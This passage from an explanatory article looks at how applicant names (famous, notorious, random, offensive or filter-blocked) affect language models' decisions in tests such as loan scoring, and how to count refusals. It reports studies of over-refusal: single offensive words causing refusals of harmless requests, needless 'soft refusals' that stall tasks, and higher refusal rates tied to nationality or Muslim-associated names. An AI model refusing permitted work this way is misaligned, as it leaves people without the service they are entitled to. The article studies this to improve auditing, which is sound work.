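The models also had no indication that the random names belonged to academics, so the increase could reflect a preference for economists over unknown people instead of for famous economists over obscure ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that an earlier version of their study found higher ratings for prominent economists than for lesser-known ones. Together, these results are stronger evidence than Sajeva and Merialdo's that a famous author's name could raise the scores given by models from that period.

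#### Famous universities

Fame can also come from an employer. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini ten papers from a leading journal under 40 invented names. Each name appeared with two famous universities, Harvard and Stanford, and two much less prestigious ones in the same states. Because the names were invented, the model's responses could not depend on anything it had learned about the authors.

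The less prestigious universities lowered the model's quality scores by about 1 percent when it acted as editor and 0.6 percent when it acted as reviewer. They also raised the share of papers it recommended rejecting as reviewer from 6.7 to 7.2 percent, an increase that was barely statistically significant. The drop in the editor's scores was more reliable and appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences.

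Showing the author's identity at all appeared to matter more than the university. By the researchers' calculation, the reviewer's rejection rate was 1.7 percentage points lower for authors at the famous universities than for papers with no name or affiliation, and about 1.2 points lower for authors at the less prestigious ones. This supports the first objection to Sajeva and Merialdo's design, since even papers by an unknown author at an obscure university were rejected less often than papers with no author shown.

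The evidence for that drop is weaker than the study's 402,500 responses make it seem. Only 500 responses per prompt were for papers without an author, and the random error in a rejection rate based on 500 responses can be as large as 1.2 percentage points. All the responses also concern the same ten papers, so repeating the prompts doesn't reveal how the model would treat other papers.

Before the experiment, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers even with the names removed, because earlier versions or news coverage had appeared in its training text. They changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer do this. A test that uses real documents needs the same check, because the model may otherwise connect the "anonymous" copy with a well-known person, which would make the name swap seem to have less effect than it should.

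A more recent experiment found no effect of prestige. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models score 165 machine-learning conference submissions on a ten-point scale. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's scores averaged 7.43 without author information, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with invented, modest-sounding ones. Pixtral Large's scores varied just as little.

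But the scores hardly varied with the quality of the papers either. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to the clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to the clearly accepted ones. When the models saw only the text, their average for every group was between 7.0 and 7.2. They also caught only 12.1 percent of the errors that Alharbi planted, such as a result in the abstract that contradicted the paper's own tables. These scores, like Claude's ratings of 5 for thin notes, would probably have stayed the same whatever the tester changed.

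### Admired and notorious names

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a current model's decisions on the same application under matched admired and notorious names. Wang and Song grouped their public figures by profession and by how steadily people looked them up, not by reputation. The studies of scientific papers used only the names of prestigious people. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested controversial names in 2019, but on systems that scored online comments.

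In the closest recent work, *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) attributed identical political posts on social media to the leaders of Spain's three main parties. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, judged each post while playing voters with different political views. Except on corruption, attributing a post to the leader closest to the voter's views reduced support for it little or not at all, while attributing it to a rival did reduce support. Attribution to Santiago Abascal, the leader of the right-wing party Vox, caused the largest drop overall.

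This suggests that a disliked name can do more harm than a liked name does good. But the model was imitating voters, and real voters often react to who is speaking. An assistant that evaluates loan applications isn't imitating voters, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what it would do. The experiment also covered only one model and three politicians.

The effect of a source's reputation may also depend on the text. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), several models rated the strength of political arguments from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when the same text was attributed to CODEPINK, an American anti-war group. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were nearly equal, at 0.72 and 0.74. A general bias against CODEPINK should have lowered both arguments' ratings by about the same amount.

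Loi thinks the model most likely compares each argument with the source's likely views. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave explanations of this kind. It lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's limit on public debt when the argument was attributed to a leader of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed out of character. In another run, the rating of an argument for relaxing the limit rose by 0.10 when it was attributed to a politician known for strict budgets, and the model treated the surprising source as a reason to take the argument more seriously.

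Loi argues that ignoring the source is not always right. If a reader can't check a claim, it may be reasonable to give more weight to someone who argues against their own interests. This reasoning applies to political testimony, but not to a loan file whose facts the bank has already confirmed. A name such as Charles Manson also doesn't show that the applicant is arguing against their own interests.

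The political results still matter for choosing notorious names. A name may lower a rating in one task and leave it unchanged in another, depending on why the person is notorious. For example, a famous fraudster's name might affect a loan decision more than an essay grade, while a name linked to plagiarism might affect the grade more. Finding that Charles Manson's name has no effect on a loan decision therefore wouldn't show that the same is true of every notorious name.

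Wang and Song's results give a rough idea of how large a proper comparison would have to be. The uncertainty range for Gemini's held-out result implies that the effect of a famous name varied from one figure to another with a standard deviation of about 1 point. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.28 points, a test would need about

(2.8 × 1 / 0.28)² = 100

matched pairs of admired and notorious people, with one run per name. It might need more, because the reactions to both names in a pair can vary.

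The tester could also borrow Wang and Song's distinction between facts and ratings by asking the model for both a loan score and whether the applicant has a criminal record, with "cannot determine" as an option. If the file doesn't mention a criminal record and the model answers "yes" for Charles Manson, it has taken a memory shortcut. If it answers "cannot determine" but still lowers the score, it may be reacting to the name's reputation or using the remembered fact without reporting it. To help separate these two explanations, the tester could add a sentence to every file confirming that the applicant has no criminal record. Since current models rarely override a fact in the text, any remaining gap in scores would point more strongly to reputation.

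## Tests with random and invented names

Random and invented names change models' answers, sometimes about as much as real names do, even though a random string of letters seems neutral because it has no owner, reputation, gender or nationality. The experiments that found this measured reading accuracy and search scores rather than decisions about people, so they are better evidence of how a meaningless name can affect a model than of how one would affect a decision on a loan application.

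### Famous, ordinary and random names in one experiment

Ji and Rzepka put all three kinds of name into the same texts. They took the famous names, such as Taylor Swift and Joseph Stalin, from a Wikipedia list of the people readers looked up most between December 2007 and January 2023. They drew the ordinary names, such as Thomas Barker and Jeanne Martin, from the 100 most common surnames on Geneanet, with up to ten first names for each. They chose 64 men's names and 36 women's to match the gender balance of the famous list.

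The researchers used two standard reading tests. In one, a model reads the start of a short everyday story and picks the better of two endings. In the other, called natural language inference, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Software found the names in each text, guessed their gender and replaced them with random names of the same gender from the famous list, the ordinary list or a mixture of both. The right answer should usually stay the same whoever the characters are.

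| System | Task | Effect of replacing the names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models and Gemini 1.0 Pro | Both | Lower accuracy in most cases, with a larger drop for famous names |
| Llama 2, two small versions | Reading tests with three worked examples | Significant differences, and many refusals to answer |
| BERT and DistilBERT, trained on the stories | Story endings | Lower accuracy, but no significant difference |
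| Several models trained on inference | Inference | Lower accuracy and a significant difference |
| VADER, a word-list tool | Rating sentiment | Scores more than 97 percent similar |

The article reports the direction of each change and significance tests, but not the size of each drop. The only accuracies it gives are four figures for the inference task, from 56.2 to 83.8 percent, and Ji and Rzepka don't say which lists of names they belong to. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

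VADER hardly changed because it looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms and applies a few rules. Most names, famous or not, aren't on the list, so they add nothing to the score. A name like Joy, which is also a positive word, could explain some of the remaining difference. But VADER can't choose a story ending, so Ji and Rzepka had to compare its sentiment scores instead of its accuracy. It also can't judge a loan file, because it ignores almost everything in the file, including the name.

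A fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model favours or penalises anyone. If a model picks the wrong ending to a story more often when the character is called Taylor Swift, it is making comprehension errors, and similar errors on a loan file could raise or lower the score. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the accuracy figure, as they do in the net shift in approvals.

#### Why random strings changed the answers

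Ji and Rzepka introduced random strings as a remedy. If famous names cause errors through their associations, a string with no associations should restore the original accuracy. They generated strings of ten random letters, such as "vipkp qixby", and kept only those that two models trained on film reviews rated neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. When they repeated the reading tests with these strings, the results still differed visibly from those for the original names.

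They concluded that the strings had confused the models, but they didn't test how. The filter checked only for positive or negative feeling, so strings that passed it could still be odd in other ways. They split into many tokens and don't look like names. The published example is in lower case, so if the strings went into the stories that way, they also lacked the capital letter that usually marks a name in English.

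A random string doesn't indicate a character's gender. In a story about Karen and Tom, "she" refers to Karen, but if both characters have random strings for names, the reader has to work out from the plot who "she" is.

The models may also have seen the original texts during training, since both tests had been public for years. Replacing a name makes a remembered text less familiar, even if the new name is as ordinary as Thomas Barker, and ordinary names did lower accuracy in most cases. Ji and Rzepka compared the random strings with the original names, so some of the difference they found may come from the replacement itself. Comparing "vipkp qixby" with Thomas Barker in the same story would show how much comes from the string being meaningless.

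### How an invented name changes a search score

A search program shows more precisely how a meaningless name can have an effect. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Ziyu Kong tested ColBERTv2, which ranks documents by how well they match a query. It turns every token in the query and the document into a vector, a list of numbers. For each query token, it finds the document token with the most similar vector, and then it adds up these best matches:

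S(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the vector of query token i, dⱼ is the vector of document token j, and their product measures how similar they are.

In one test, the query was "Who is an experienced doctor?" and the document was a one-sentence professional profile. The profile scored 2.474 when it was about Neha and 2.724 when it was about Jasmine, a difference of about 10 percent of the average score. The score is a sum of token matches, so Kong could subtract one profile's matches from the other's to see where the difference arose. The token "doctor" matched Neha's profile better by 0.011, while "who" matched it worse by 0.030.

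Neither name appears in the query, but the name still affects the score because ColBERTv2 computes each token's vector from the whole text. Changing Neha to Jasmine therefore also changes the vectors of words such as "experience". In a smaller set of comparisons that Kong traced, the name itself was the best match for grammatical words in the query, such as "who" and "is", less than 1 percent of the time, but swapping the name changed which document token matched them best in 64 percent of cases. A meaningless string can affect the neighbouring words in the same way. The name swaps didn't change the scores from an older keyword method, which only counts words shared with the query.

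Kong measured sensitivity as the size of the change in score divided by the average of the two scores.

| Edit | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Real name to invented name | Emily to Zephyrox | 13.7% |
| Real name to another real name | Emily to Lakisha | 11.4% |
| Institution | Harvard to Stanford | 4.7% |
| Adjective | dedicated to committed | 3.4% |
| Number | ten to fifteen | 1.5% |

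The invented names changed the score about as much as the real ones. With only five pairs of words for each kind of edit, the gap between 13.7 and 11.4 percent could easily be due to chance. In addition, all five invented names replaced "Emily", so anything unusual about how the program handles that name would affect all of those tests.

The percentages also depend on Kong's setup, which differed from the official method in several ways, such as how it marked queries and documents. An earlier version of the study left out the step that shortens each vector from 768 numbers to 128, and restoring it raised the average effect of a name swap in the main experiment from 3.0 to 9.7 percent. The figures therefore can't be used to predict how a search service would behave in ordinary use.

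The earlier version had a second error. Its software replaced "ten" with "fifteen" wherever those three letters appeared, which turned "extensive" into "exfifteensive". As a result, 80 of the 120 number tests compared a real word with a nonsense word. Automatically replacing an applicant's name could cause the same error. For example, changing Mark to Qzxvk could turn "Marketing" into "Qzxvketing".

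Kong also ran a ranking test in which every candidate had the same name, then changed that name for all of them at once. The top candidate changed in 17 percent of pools of ten and 45.5 percent of pools of fifty. The shared name couldn't directly favour one candidate over another, but it affected each profile's wording differently. If random strings behave like the real names Kong used, giving every applicant the same one would not guarantee that the name doesn't affect the ranking.

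### Renamed characters: confusion or lost memory

When accuracy falls after a name change, the new name may have confused the model, or the old name may have helped it remember the text. Both explanations are possible for an experiment in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote questions about *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama in which characters often hide insults in polite remarks. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant so quickly, which hints that the emperor may not be the father. The models had to choose what the speaker really meant, what a listener concluded, or whether the remark was sincere.

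For 508 of these questions, the researchers made two more versions, each with its own set of new names. They changed nicknames and titles that contained a name, but kept the dialogue, ranks and relationships. They had already removed 17 questions that depended on the original names or had other unresolved problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original names | First new set | Second new set | Average change, in points |
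|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9 | 58.1 | 58.3 | −9.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5 | 52.4 | 53.0 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | −3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8 | 56.7 | 59.8 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training on this task | 63.4 | 64.2 | 64.0 | +0.7 |

Comparing the two new sets gives a rough idea of the noise. Qwen3.8-Max's totals for them differ by one question, and both are about 50 questions below its original total, so its loss is probably real. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results for the two sets differ by 3.1 points, almost as much as its average loss, so much of that loss could come from which new names the researchers happened to choose.

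#### Evidence for each explanation

The drama is based on a novel first published online, and fans have analysed its dialogue line by line. A model that had read some of this material could use the original names to recall who was plotting against whom. Kang and colleagues don't know how much of it was in the models' training data. Qwen3.8-Max had the most correct answers on the original version and lost the most, which fits the memory explanation. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came second on the original version, lost the least of the four.

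New names didn't lower the specially trained model's accuracy. This is evidence against a simple form of the confusion explanation, in which new names always confuse a model of that size. The model was Qwen3-8B, trained partly on 338 worked examples that led from evidence in the dialogue to the speaker's intention. These examples used the drama's original names, so a model that had only memorised facts about the characters should have done worse with new ones. However, the training may have taught the model to cope with names that would otherwise have confused it.

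Older evidence from detective stories is just as hard to interpret. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) asked three models from the GPT-4 family to name the culprit in out-of-copyright mysteries that the models had probably seen in training. Gupta reports in the results section that accuracy fell after swapping all the characters' names, but was higher when the characters had the names of Harry Potter characters or film stars. This suggests that losing the original names was not the only problem, because the film stars' names replaced them too.

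The swap may have made the models' memories misleading. If it exchanged names within a story, a model that remembered James Windibank as the culprit would accuse whichever character now had his name. But Gupta states in the abstract that accuracy fell particularly with widely recognised names, which contradicts the results section, so the experiment can't settle the question.

A better test would change the names in two stories, one that the model remembers and one that it doesn't. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play, used five checks to find stories of the second kind. The researchers asked each model to identify the work from its first 300 words, fill in a missing character name, continue a passage word for word, predict the ending, and say whether it knew the story by its title. They kept a story only if none of the models showed any memory of the text. The tester could then calculate

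effect of lost memory = loss in the remembered story − loss in the unknown story

Suppose a model's score drops 10 points when the characters in the famous drama get new names, and 4 points when the same is done to an unknown drama of similar difficulty. Of the 10 points, about 4 would then come from confusion and about 6 from the model failing to recall the famous drama. A bank can avoid most of this recall problem by writing new loan files for its test, since they won't be in the model's training data.

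### Whether meaningless words have associations

A meaningless string could still affect a model through its sound. When people are shown a rounded shape and a pointed one, about 95 percent match the made-up word "bouba" with the rounded shape and "kiki" with the pointed one, according to *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026). If language models have learned similar associations from text, they may treat some random strings as friendlier or more dangerous than others.

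In *Bouba Beats Kiki*, Blumer and colleagues tested real first names, numbers and fictional cities, most of which had meaningful names such as Silverglade. Despite the title, they didn't test meaningless words. First names with a larger share of soft "bouba" sounds won between 53 and 62 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. This is weak evidence of a preference, because when the researchers put the names into three random orders as a check, one order gave the softer names a win rate of 58 percent.

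The results were much clearer for numbers. When asked to choose between two numbers from 0 to 999, the five models chose the larger one 70 to 79 percent of the time. So even labels like "Applicant 912" and "Applicant 14" may affect a model's decision, although this preference may disappear once the model has a full application to read.

*Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on meaningless words. The researchers built 2,930 words from two simple syllables, like "kiki", excluding any found in English, French, Japanese or Korean dictionaries. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to place the words on scales such as sharp or round, masculine or feminine, and dangerous or safe. They predicted people's answers from ratings in earlier research on speech sounds.

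On average, the models agreed with the predictions better than chance on 13 of 19 scales, including sharp or round. This could be a coincidence. If the models had their own associations, unrelated to people's, they would beat chance on about half the scales, and on 13 or more about one time in twelve.

In a name test, however, a string that a model consistently treats as dangerous isn't neutral, even if people would find it harmless. Jeong and colleagues asked about these qualities directly and left out combinations of words and scales for which they predicted no clear association. Their results therefore show that a meaningless word can have associations for a model, but not that these associations would change a loan score. They also used words that are easy to pronounce, so the results may not apply to names that are hard to pronounce, such as Qzxvk Wplrt.

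### Finding a reference when no name is neutral

A name without fame, gender or ethnicity still has a spelling, a length and a number of tokens, and it either resembles a person's name or doesn't. It is also less like the names that usually appear on such a file. A model can react to any of these properties. Leaving the field blank doesn't help, because a missing name is unusual too. In the experiment by Howell and colleagues, the model appeared to reject papers without an author more often than papers by unknown authors at obscure universities.

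A tester can't subtract the effect of having a name from a score, because there is no score for an application with no name and no gap where the name should be. "Neutral" therefore has to mean close to the result for ordinary names. Write s(n) for the average score under the name n, and s̄ for the average over many ordinary names. The name n is neutral for this model and this task if

|s(n) − s̄| ≤ ε

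where ε is again the tester's tolerance. If ordinary names average 70.2 points, a random string averages 68.9 and the tolerance is 1 point, the string isn't neutral. The same string could pass with another model or another task.

The average is more reliable than the score for Daniel Mercer alone. If the scores for ordinary names have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 16 names has an error of about 2/√16 = 0.5 points, plus noise from sampling the model's answers. Using Mercer as the only reference could make the random string look up to several points better or worse than it is.

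A bank does not need a perfectly neutral name. A random string that changes the loan score by only a tenth of a point is neutral enough for almost any purpose. The argument that no name is neutral in principle does not establish how large the effects are. None of these experiments asked a current language model to assess an applicant with a random name, so the bank would have to measure the effect itself.

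A test with random names should use many strings, since there are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters and the result for one may not hold for others. To find out why a score changes, the tester can also ask the model, for each name, to report the applicant's income, years in the job and missed payments along with the score. If the model gets these facts wrong more often for Qzxvk Wplrt than for Mercer, the string is making the file harder to read. If it gets them right and still gives a lower score, it is probably reacting to the name itself rather than misreading the file.

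Confusion is more likely when a file contains several people. If the loan file also includes a guarantor who earns $90,000, the model has to match each income to the right person. The tester can replace the applicant's name, the guarantor's name or both with random strings and check whether the model still reports the applicant's income as $52,000.

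## Offensive names, blocked names and refusals

An insult or a slur in the name field can leave the tester with no decision to compare. If the applicant is called Worthless Idiot, a filter may block the file before the model reads it. Or the model may decline the task because the word triggers its safety training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. In either case the model has not assessed the applicant's income or payment history, so offensive names need separate handling. A different failure can occur when a model treats text in the name field as an instruction.

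### Where a refusal can come from

Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal. The model may write in ordinary text that it won't help. A classifier, a separate program that looks for violations of Anthropic's policies, may cut off the answer. The service may also reject the request with an error code because the input failed a check. Microsoft's content filter also returns an error for a blocked prompt, and it labels an answer it has cut "content_filter".

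A refusal by Anthropic's classifier arrives as a successful response, so a program that looks only for errors will miss it. Skipping errors will also silently drop every blocked prompt.

Anthropic also advises developers to retry refused requests automatically on another Claude model. Retrying makes sense for a bank that needs an answer, but in a name test, one model could score Daniel Mercer's file and another could score Worthless Idiot's. The tester should switch off retries or record which model answered each request. If the bank itself uses retries, the test should also include a run with them on.

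Filters differ in what they flag. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined three guardrails, which are models that judge whether a text is safe. Their verdicts correlated with those of a simple list of banned words, but one of them, Llama-Guard, often disagreed with the other two. When it flagged sentences that simpler filters had passed, about a third of its warnings concerned privacy. A loan file contains many personal details, so a guardrail like this might block it under any name. The tester can only tell whether the name caused the block by sending the same file under an ordinary name, such as Daniel Mercer.

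### Names that ChatGPT would not write

The best-documented case of blocked names involved ordinary names. Over the weekend of 30 November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer". It returned "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Users also found it for Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

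OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses", according to Inquirer Tech's *ChatGPT down worldwide, in time for Apple Intelligence upgrade* (2024). The company declined to say whether a privacy request was involved. By Tuesday ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names still caused the error.

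Some of these people had complained about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot had described him as guilty in a bribery case, though his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* says a reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after the threat. Turley had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data.

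Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why David Mayer was on the list. Techdirt suggests that the name referred to a theatre historian who had been confused on terrorist watch lists with a man who sometimes used the same name. If that guess is right, the block was meant to protect the historian from mistaken identity, but it also affected everyone else with his name.

#### A filter outside the model

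The errors appeared only in the ChatGPT apps. Willison (2024) noted that developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) were unaffected, which suggests the cause was a filter in the app rather than anything the models had learned. A tester who used only the API would have missed the errors, while a clerk who pasted David Mayer's loan application into ChatGPT could have got one. The test therefore has to use the same product and settings as the bank.

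The filter seems to have checked ChatGPT's answers. 404 Media reported that the error appeared even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, a prompt that doesn't contain the name. ChatGPT also sometimes wrote "David" and stopped. If the filter checked only answers, a loan prompt that asked for just "approve" or "deny" might have worked, while one that asked for a written summary might have failed as soon as the model repeated the applicant's name. The tester should therefore also use the bank's answer format.

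Even an ordinary control name could be on a block list. The name David Mayer has been blocked, though it looks as harmless as Daniel Mercer. A few trial runs with each name before the main test will show whether it is blocked.

### Real surnames that trip profanity filters

Software blocked innocent names long before language models existed. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because its profanity filter found an obscene word inside the town's name. A filter that searches for strings of letters will also stop people called Cockburn or Dickinson. Searching only for whole words solves the problem for them, but not for someone whose entire surname is Dick or Butts.

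Surnames like Cockburn belong in the test because real applicants have them. The bank has a reason to query an application from "Worthless Idiot" but not one from Daniel Cockburn, so a refusal or a lower score because of Cockburn's name is an error. Such surnames probably appear many times in a language model's training text, so the model may handle them well, but a word filter placed in front of it could still block them.

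### What offensive words do to a model's answers

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have put insults or slurs in the name field of a decision task. The closest evidence comes from experiments with offensive words elsewhere in a text.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested whether one irrelevant word can make a model refuse a harmless request. They scanned 71,583 words and measured how far each one moved the internal state of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, in a direction linked to refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes moved it furthest. They then added each of the ten highest-ranked words to the end of 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words.

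In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. That is less likely on a loan form, where the label "applicant name" marks the word as a name. The ten words were also much stronger than "idiot", and Zhang and colleagues counted a response as a refusal even if the model declined and then answered. Their result shows that a single word can cause a refusal, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to how often a name would cause one. The ranking of words also differed between the eight models they scanned, so a name that one model accepts may cause another to refuse.

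*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) found that "stupid" and "trump" were among the words that best predicted a refusal by ChatGPT. The words themselves may not have caused the refusals, because the prompts came from a collection of insincere questions, many of which ChatGPT might have refused without them. Zhang and colleagues later avoided this problem by keeping the request the same and changing only the added word.

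Offensive words also cause false alarms when a model acts as the filter. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) tested GPT-4o on comments from three collections. The model wrongly labeled 36 to 73 percent of the comments with an offensive term as toxic, depending on the collection, compared with 6 to 8 percent of those without one. The comments with offensive terms may have been closer to the borderline in other ways, so the terms may not explain the whole difference.

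#### What a direct test would have to measure

A direct test would run the same loan files under Daniel Mercer, the harmless non-name Overnight Guest, Daniel Cockburn and several offensive names. Mild insults, obscene words and slurs should be separate groups, because one kind may cause refusals when another doesn't.

The tester could also move the insult out of the name field, for example by making Daniel Mercer an employee of a record label called Worthless Idiot. If the model refuses that file just as often, it is reacting to the words wherever they appear. If it refuses only when the insult is the applicant's name, the position matters too. For each version, the tester would need the refusal rate, approval rate and average score, with a noise baseline for each.

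### Four outcomes to record

Suppose the model approves a file under Daniel Mercer's name. The same file under an offensive name can have four outcomes.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Same decision | "Approve" |
| Changed decision | "Deny" |
| Decision with a remark about the name | "Approve, but confirm the applicant's legal name" |
| Refusal | "I can't assist with that request", an error code or an empty answer |

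A model can remark on a name whichever decision it makes, so the tester should record both the remark and the decision. For the name Worthless Idiot, the best response is to leave the score unchanged and ask for confirmation of the name.

A model that asks the user to confirm the name but gives no score has not completed the task. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) calls a needless request for clarification that stalls a task a "soft refusal", because the user still doesn't get the service. But if the prompt offers "refer to staff" as an option, choosing it is a valid decision and should be counted separately.

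Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, show why refusals should be counted separately from remarks such as disclaimers. They asked three small models about renting a room to, or working with, Americans and North Koreans described as having various mental health conditions. One model, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two refused none. Among the remaining answers from all three models, however, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Combining the two counts would have hidden part of the difference in refusals.

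#### Finding the refusals

Searching for stock phrases is an unreliable way to find refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72 percent of them had identical wording. Newer models vary their wording more and usually give a reason, so a list of phrases that worked for GPT-4o will miss many of their refusals.

A text search for refusals can miss some because of punctuation. In a second set of prompts, about what action to take, Kashif and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused 1.76 times as often for North Koreans as for Americans. In 20 of the refusals about North Koreans, the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe. A search for the straight apostrophe missed all 20, which reduced the ratio to 1.15.

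A loan test can avoid most of this trouble because the prompt asks for an answer in a fixed form. Software can accept any response that contains a valid decision, and the tester can read the rest.

### How to count refusals

Suppose a bank runs 1,000 files under an ordinary name and again under an offensive one. These results are invented.

| Name | Approved | Rejected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
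| Ordinary | 520 | 480 | 0 |
| Offensive | 500 | 470 | 30 |

The ordinary name has an approval rate of 52.0 percent. If the tester drops the refusals, the offensive name has 500 approvals in 970 files, or 51.5 percent, which is half a point lower. If the tester counts refusals as not approved, it has 500 in 1,000, or 50.0 percent, which is 2 points lower. With a noise baseline of 4.5 percent, as in the earlier example, the random error would be about 0.7 points, so the smaller gap could easily be chance and the larger one probably isn't.

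The tester can also work out what would have happened if the model had answered every file. With N files, A approvals and R refusals, the approval rate must lie between two bounds:

A/N ≤ approval rate ≤ (A + R)/N

Here the bounds are 50.0 and 53.0 percent. The offensive name could have lowered the approval rate by as much as 2 points or raised it by as much as 1, and the totals can't show which. The bounds always differ by the refusal rate, here 3 percentage points.

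Dropping the refusals also makes the comparison uneven, because the ordinary name's 52.0 percent includes 30 files that the offensive name's 51.5 percent leaves out. The tester can correct this by removing the same 30 files from the ordinary name's results. If 25 of them were approved under the ordinary name, that name has 495 approvals in the remaining 970 files, or 51.0 percent, which is half a point below the offensive name's rate. If 5 were approved, the ordinary name has 515 approvals, or 53.1 percent, which is about a point and a half above it.

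Many studies drop refusals, including Ji and Rzepka's test of famous names. This is reasonable for studying how the model judges the files it answers, because a refusal contains no decision to score. But dropping refusals fails when the name itself causes them. Kashif and colleagues also tried scoring refusals like any other answer, using seven tools for detecting biased text. None properly identified the difference in refusals between groups. One tool, a list of biased words, rated polite refusals as unbiased, so including them made the model look less biased against the group it refused more often.

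Inoffensive names can also affect how often a model refuses. Kashif and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 refused harmless prompts far more often when they contained names associated with Muslims than with White people. A discrimination audit that discarded those refusals would have missed the difference.

For the loan test, the tester should report the approval rate among all files (50.0 percent), the approval rate among answered files (51.5 percent) and the refusal rate (3.0 percent). Which approval rate matters more to applicants depends on what the bank does after a refusal. If its software treats a missing answer as a rejection, applicants face the 50.0 percent rate. If a loan officer handles the 30 unanswered files, some of those applicants may still get the loan, but they will wait longer for it.

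## What a pass or a failure shows

A model fails a name test when a probe name changes its decisions by more than the noise baseline, and passes otherwise. A failure shows that the model reacted to something about the name, and the tester needs the control names to work out what. A pass shows that any effect was too small for the test to detect, which means little if the test could have missed a large effect.

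### Working out what caused a failure

If changing the applicant's name to Qzxvk Wplrt lowers the loan score, the model has reacted to some property of the string, such as its spelling or token count, but the result doesn't show which one.

If the score changes under the name Taylor Swift but not under Taylor Whitcomb, Kelsey Swift or Tayler Swift, neither the first name nor the surname can explain the change by itself. The most likely cause is something the model has learned about the singer.

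The table covers the main patterns that the loan panel could produce.

| Names that change the score | What this supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Qzxvk Wplrt, but not Nalvo Pirte | The model reacts to some property of the string | Token count, odd spelling, suspicion of an error or prank, misreading of the file |
| Qzxvk Wplrt, Nalvo Pirte and Windfield Mercer | The model reacts to unfamiliar names | Rarity, token count |
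| Taylor Swift, but not Taylor Whitcomb, Kelsey Swift or Tayler Swift | The model uses something it has learned about the singer | Remembered facts, reputation, suspicion of a joke |
| Taylor Swift and Taylor Whitcomb, equally | The model reacts to the first name | The gender, age or class it suggests, token count |
| Charles Manson, but not Fred Rogers | The model reacts to something about Manson's name | His reputation, his criminal record, a quirk of the name |
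| Worthless Idiot, but not Overnight Guest | The model reacts to the insult | Safety training, suspicion of a prank |
| Worthless Idiot and Overnight Guest, equally | The model reacts to words that aren't a name | Suspicion of a false identity, confusion |
| None, although a small cut in income does | Any effect of these names is too small for the test to detect | Small effects, reactions to ordinary names or other details |
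| None, and a large cut in income doesn't either | Nothing about names | An effect of any size |

To use the table, the tester has to compare the names directly with each other. Suppose Taylor Swift scores 3 points more than the control name, Kelsey Whitcomb, and Tayler Swift scores 1.5 points more, and the difference between any two names has a random error of 1.2 points. Only Taylor Swift differs significantly from the control. But the 1.5-point gap between Taylor and Tayler could easily be chance, so the tester can't yet conclude that the exact spelling matters.

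A large score gap between two names is also weak evidence if the tester picked out the pair after seeing the results. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared Indian surnames from disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames and found no significant difference overall. Yet GPT-OSS-120B scored the same weakened résumé at 55 for Pooja Nadar and 78 for Pooja Duraisamy. With 80 names tried on every résumé, some pairs will score far apart by chance, and there were equally large gaps in the opposite direction.

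#### Failures that the method creates

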